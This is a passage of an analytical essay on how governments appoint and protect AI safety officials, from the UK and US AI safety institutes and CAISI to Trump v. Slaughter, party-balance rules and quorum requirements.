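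Hogarth's essay is fairly good evidence of his views because he published it before he took the post. He had also invested in many AI companies, including Anthropic, and he agreed to measures to deal with the conflicts of interest. An outsider could therefore have expected him to be either stricter or more lenient than the ministers who chose him.

The taskforce could hire researchers and test models, but it had no legal power to demand access to a model or stop a release. In November 2023, it became the AI Safety Institute, with Hogarth still as chair, and the government said the institute would not be a regulator. Ministers with no intention of slowing AI development could have appointed him at little risk, so his appointment was weak evidence of their intentions.

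The institute became a serious testing organisation. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. But Hogarth's call for a slowdown did not become British policy.

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 kept Hogarth on. In February 2025, it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on crime and national security. Hogarth said the institute had focused on security from the start. Outsiders could not tell from this whether he had persuaded the government, been persuaded by it, or agreed with it all along.

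### Paul Christiano at the US AI Safety Institute

The United States set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory known for careful measurement. In March 2024, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over plans to give Christiano a senior post there. They feared that the institute's objectivity would suffer from his ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible, and to longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. One source claimed that the Commerce Department had rushed his hiring without telling staff.

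The report relied on two anonymous sources with "direct knowledge of the situation" and did not say whether they worked at NIST, so it is weak evidence of how many people objected. The objection itself was reasonable, because an official who expects catastrophe may interpret an ambiguous test as a sign of danger.

Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists replied that President Biden's executive order on AI had given the institute tasks for which Christiano was "extremely qualified", such as assessing chemical, biological and nuclear risks. But he understood why scientists used to well-grounded measurement might worry about testing for hypothetical risks. He said he hoped the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, would reconsider the appointment if it drove out NIST's best scientists.

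She went ahead in April. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* named Christiano Head of AI Safety. Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* quotes her defence that she had chosen people who were "the best in their fields". (The headline is wrong about his job, because Elizabeth Kelly was the institute's director.)

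If the staff's anger was as serious as VentureBeat's sources claimed, Raimondo gave something up by appointing Christiano, much as the Greek prime minister did by choosing an economics professor his ministers disliked. But Christiano's post gave him no power over model releases. The institute could test only the models that companies agreed to share. In August 2024, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to new models before and after release.

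President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and in June his administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Christiano was still advising it in September 2026, when he joined OpenAI's board. The administration wanted less regulation but kept him, a well-known pessimist, which was an easy concession because he could not block anything as an adviser.

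### Three heads of CAISI in one year

CAISI's leadership changed twice in 2026. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the administration asked Collin Burns, then CAISI's director, to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced him in April but left in July.

Burns's removal seems to have had more to do with his ties to Anthropic than with how cautious he was. The administration was in a dispute with the company, and Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) reports that in June the Commerce Department temporarily imposed export restrictions affecting it. Most people who have built advanced models did so at a few companies, so a government that rules out people from one of them loses a good part of the available expertise.

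The episode also suggests that a government's leaders may disagree about whom to appoint. If the Post's account is right, the officials who chose Burns either did not know about his time at Anthropic or did not mind it, but the White House objected to it. An official may therefore have a department's support and still lose the job because someone higher up objects.

The Commerce Department gave no public reason for Fall's departure, but *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) cites a department official who said everyone had understood Fall's appointment to be interim. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became CAISI's acting director while the department looked for a permanent director.

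Such short terms make it almost impossible to judge a director by her decisions. If CAISI tested six major models a year, a director who stayed for three months would oversee only one or two tests. An acting director may also avoid starting a dispute that a permanent successor would have to continue.

CAISI examines unreleased models from five developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Jay Obernolte, a Republican member of Congress, wants a law making it a permanent unit of NIST. The law would make CAISI harder to abolish but would not by itself protect its director.

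### Jay Clayton and the Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), it will consult consumers, religious organisations, AI companies and others. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the task force has 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the federal government should do. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due at the start of February 2027.

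The task force will also review how the government learns about hacks and other AI incidents, and recommend ways to improve the government's response "under existing authorities". Its other leaders are the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. As described, Clayton's role does not give him the power to stop a release, although the other leaders may have relevant powers in their own agencies.

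Clayton's public statements about AI are close to Trump's. He told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". Népszava's *Trump megnevezte a Fehér Ház AI-főnökét* (in Hungarian) reports that in a CNBC interview he called AI a matter of national security and rejected halting its development.

Clayton's record as a financial regulator does not show that he will act against the president's wishes. He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, from 2017 to 2020, when it set up a cyber unit and brought 57 cases over digital assets such as cryptocurrencies. But Trump was sceptical of cryptocurrencies then and said in 2021 that governments should regulate them very strictly.

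Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026) notes that he also chaired the board of Apollo Global Management, an investment company that, according to Népszava, has put billions of dollars into AI and digital infrastructure. On this evidence, his appointment follows the ally principle fairly closely. An ally of the president may find it easier to get departments to cooperate, so this does not make him a poor choice to coordinate them. But outsiders who doubt the president's approach to AI have no reason to be reassured by Clayton's approval of it.

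### How the EU chooses its scientific panel

The European Union has tried to secure independence through its rules for choosing advisers. Its AI Act sets up a scientific panel to help the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Commission picks up to 60 members from experts who apply, for renewable two-year terms.

Members of the Commission's expert panel must have current expertise and be independent of every AI provider. They may not take instructions from anyone, and each must publish a declaration of interests. These rules make ties to the industry easier to check than at most AI bodies. But the Commission chooses the experts who advise its own office, and the rules do not require any of them to disagree with it. It could fill the panel with well-qualified people who share its views.

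The panel's main power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission may then use its legal powers to investigate, but does not have to. If the panel disagreed with the Commission, it could make a risk hard to ignore but could not take a model off the market.

Members' terms are renewable, so those who hope for reappointment have some reason to please the Commission. A single longer term would weaken this incentive, but the EU would find it harder to replace a member whose expertise was out of date.

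### The dismissal of the inspectors general

American law has long tried to protect officials who investigate their own government. Inspectors general look for waste and misconduct inside federal departments. A president can dismiss one for almost any reason, but a 2022 law requires him to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed explanation.

On 24 January 2025, four days after returning to office, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and specific reasons that the law requires. Eight of them sued. In September, Judge Ana Reyes found that he had broken the law but refused to reinstate them, because he could then give notice and dismiss them again 30 days later.

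The law was meant to work like the penalty in Lohmann's model of central banking, by making interference possible but awkward. The penalty turned out to be small because Trump's party controlled both houses of Congress, which was entitled to an explanation but had little interest in demanding one. Rogoff noticed the same weakness in legislative delays, which protect a central bank only if somebody wants to use them. A similar notice rule for an AI safety official would help most when the president's party did not control Congress.

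### *Trump v. Slaughter*

Members of many federal commissions had stronger protection against dismissal. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, has five members with seven-year terms. By law, a president could dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025, Trump dismissed its two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He wrote that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of any of the failings listed in the law.

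Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her in *Trump v. Slaughter*, holding six to three that the protection was unconstitutional. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president, who needs subordinates to carry out the laws for him and can answer for what they do only if he can remove them. Roberts found support for this in the debates of the first Congress in 1789 and in a 1926 decision about a dismissed postmaster.

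The Court had upheld the same protection for the FTC in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor*, reasoning that the commission did not exercise executive power. Roberts answered that the FTC now makes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies under about 80 laws, and that all of this is executive work. The Court overruled what remained of the 1935 decision.

With this reasoning, the majority rejects the commitment argument for independent officials, because in its view an official like Majone's trustee answers to nobody the public elected. According to the official summary of the decision, neither Congress nor the courts may "saddle [the President] with those with whom he cannot work".

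Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by two colleagues. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), she argued that the Constitution has no general clause on removal, that the historical evidence is more mixed than the majority claimed, and that Congress had relied on for-cause removal protections since 1887. She also asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt.

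That exemption came from *Trump v. Cook*, which the Court decided the same day. According to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), the Court refused to suspend an order reinstating a Federal Reserve governor, citing the central bank's unique history. The institution that Rogoff's argument was designed for therefore kept its protection because it resembles early American banks, not because independence makes it credible, and a new AI regulator could not claim such a history.

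### What the ruling means for appointing a critic

A president can still appoint an AI official who disagrees with him, but Congress probably can't stop him from dismissing her once she has power over companies. The Supreme Court treats enforcing a law against private parties as executive power, and an official who could block a model's release would be exercising that power. The law therefore adds little to what Jensen called reappointment costs, though dismissing her would still hurt the president politically.

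The ruling might not apply to an adviser who only tests models and publishes the results. The Court left open whether Congress can protect officials who exercise no executive power, and Gibson Dunn notes that bodies within the legislative branch may also fall outside the ruling. Congress may therefore be able to protect a critic only if she cannot block anything. She could still be useful if outsiders act on what she publishes. For example, a hospital or an insurer might refuse a model she had criticised.

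The ruling's effect on officials below the head of an agency, such as CAISI's technical staff, is less clear. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that parts of the majority opinion were "exceptionally broad" and made no exception for civil service protections. Other Supreme Court precedents still protect many federal employees, so a cautious scientist at CAISI may now have more job security than the director of a powerful AI regulator.

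The ruling also makes a critic's appointment a weaker signal of the president's intentions, because he can dismiss her. The appointment may still reveal something about those intentions, as the appointment of technocratic finance ministers did in Europe. An American president who chose a critic over a political ally would also be making a sacrifice, especially if the Senate had to confirm her.

### Whether party-balance rules produce real disagreement

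Congress can also put dissenters into government by requiring party balance. More than half of federal agencies led by several members allow no more than a bare majority of them to come from one party. A president could try to get around this by choosing members of the other party who agree with him.

In *Partisan Balance With Bite*, Feinstein and Hemel (2018) tested whether presidents do this. They collected data on 722 appointees to 23 agencies between 1979 and 2014, and could estimate the politics of 578 of them from their campaign donations. Scores run from −2 (the most liberal donors) to 2 (the most conservative), with a standard deviation of 1. The table compares each president's appointees from his own party with those from the other party.

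| President | Average score, own party | Average score, other party | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carter (from 1979) | −0.49 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Reagan | 0.80 | −0.01 | 0.80 |
| George H. W. Bush | 0.85 | −0.16 | 1.01 |
| Clinton | −0.88 | 0.75 | 1.62 |
| George W. Bush | 0.87 | −0.83 | 1.70 |
| Obama (to 2014) | −1.02 | 0.90 | 1.92 |

Under Reagan, the average Democratic appointee to a party-balanced agency was a centrist. By Obama's time, the gap between Democratic and Republican appointees was more than twice as large, and the Republicans he chose were about as conservative as those a Republican president would have chosen. He seems to have appointed conservatives because of the party-balance requirement, since his appointees to other senior posts formed a single liberal group, while those to the party-balanced agencies split into a liberal group and a conservative group.

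Feinstein and Hemel considered whether the Senate had forced presidents to choose real opponents, or whether presidents had run out of qualified people in the other party who agreed with them, as liberal Republicans and conservative Democrats became rare. The evidence favours the second explanation. In November 2013, the Senate changed its rules so that Republicans could no longer block Obama's nominees. If Republican pressure had been the reason, he should then have chosen more liberal Republicans, but the Republicans he chose over the next year were slightly more conservative, by 0.18 points. Across the whole period, presidents did not choose stronger opponents when the other party held more Senate seats.

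The appointees do not appear to have been faking their party loyalties, either. Feinstein and Hemel compared donations by members of the Federal Communications Commission in the eight years before and after their appointment, and found only slight, inconsistent changes. Even Trump at first followed the pattern, according to Feinstein and Hemel's *Partisan Balance Requirements From Carter to Obama (and Trump)*. In 2017 he nominated Richard Glick, a lawyer for the Senate's Democrats and a regular Democratic donor, to the federal energy commission.

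Donations measure general political leanings, though, and are a weak guide to how much risk someone would accept from an AI model. A party-balance rule works when party membership is a good guide to a candidate's views. Lawmakers from both American parties have called for more action on AI safety, so a president who wanted fast releases could probably find a qualified member of the other party who agreed. In this respect, AI policy today may be more like general politics in 1979, when party was a weaker guide to views, than in 2014. A rule that reserved seats for people with different professional backgrounds might do better, but only if background predicted how strict they would be.

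### Rules that make dismissal backfire

Since *Slaughter*, a president can also appoint members of the other party and then dismiss them. A party-balance rule usually limits how many seats his own party may hold but doesn't require him to fill the rest, so three allies and two empty seats would satisfy the FTC's rule. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Trump has also dismissed Democratic members of agencies that deal with workplace discrimination and unsafe products. According to BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*, Justice Elena Kagan warned in 2025 that this power could "extinguish the agencies' bipartisanship and independence".

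The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority of votes, before an agency can act. Suppose an AI commission had five members, no more than three from the president's party, and needed four votes for any decision. If the president dismissed both members from the other party, the remaining three could not make any decisions.

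This would deter a president who wanted fast releases only if developers needed the commission's approval to release a model. Dismissing both opponents would then stop every release. If developers could release models unless the commission objected, its inaction would give him what he wanted.

Even under the first rule, he could dismiss one opponent and keep the more agreeable one. All four remaining members would have to agree, so she would have a veto, but she would also know that her colleague had been dismissed. To pass such a rule, Congress would probably need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto. The rule would also slow decisions that nobody disputed, such as releasing a model that hospitals or software defenders urgently needed.
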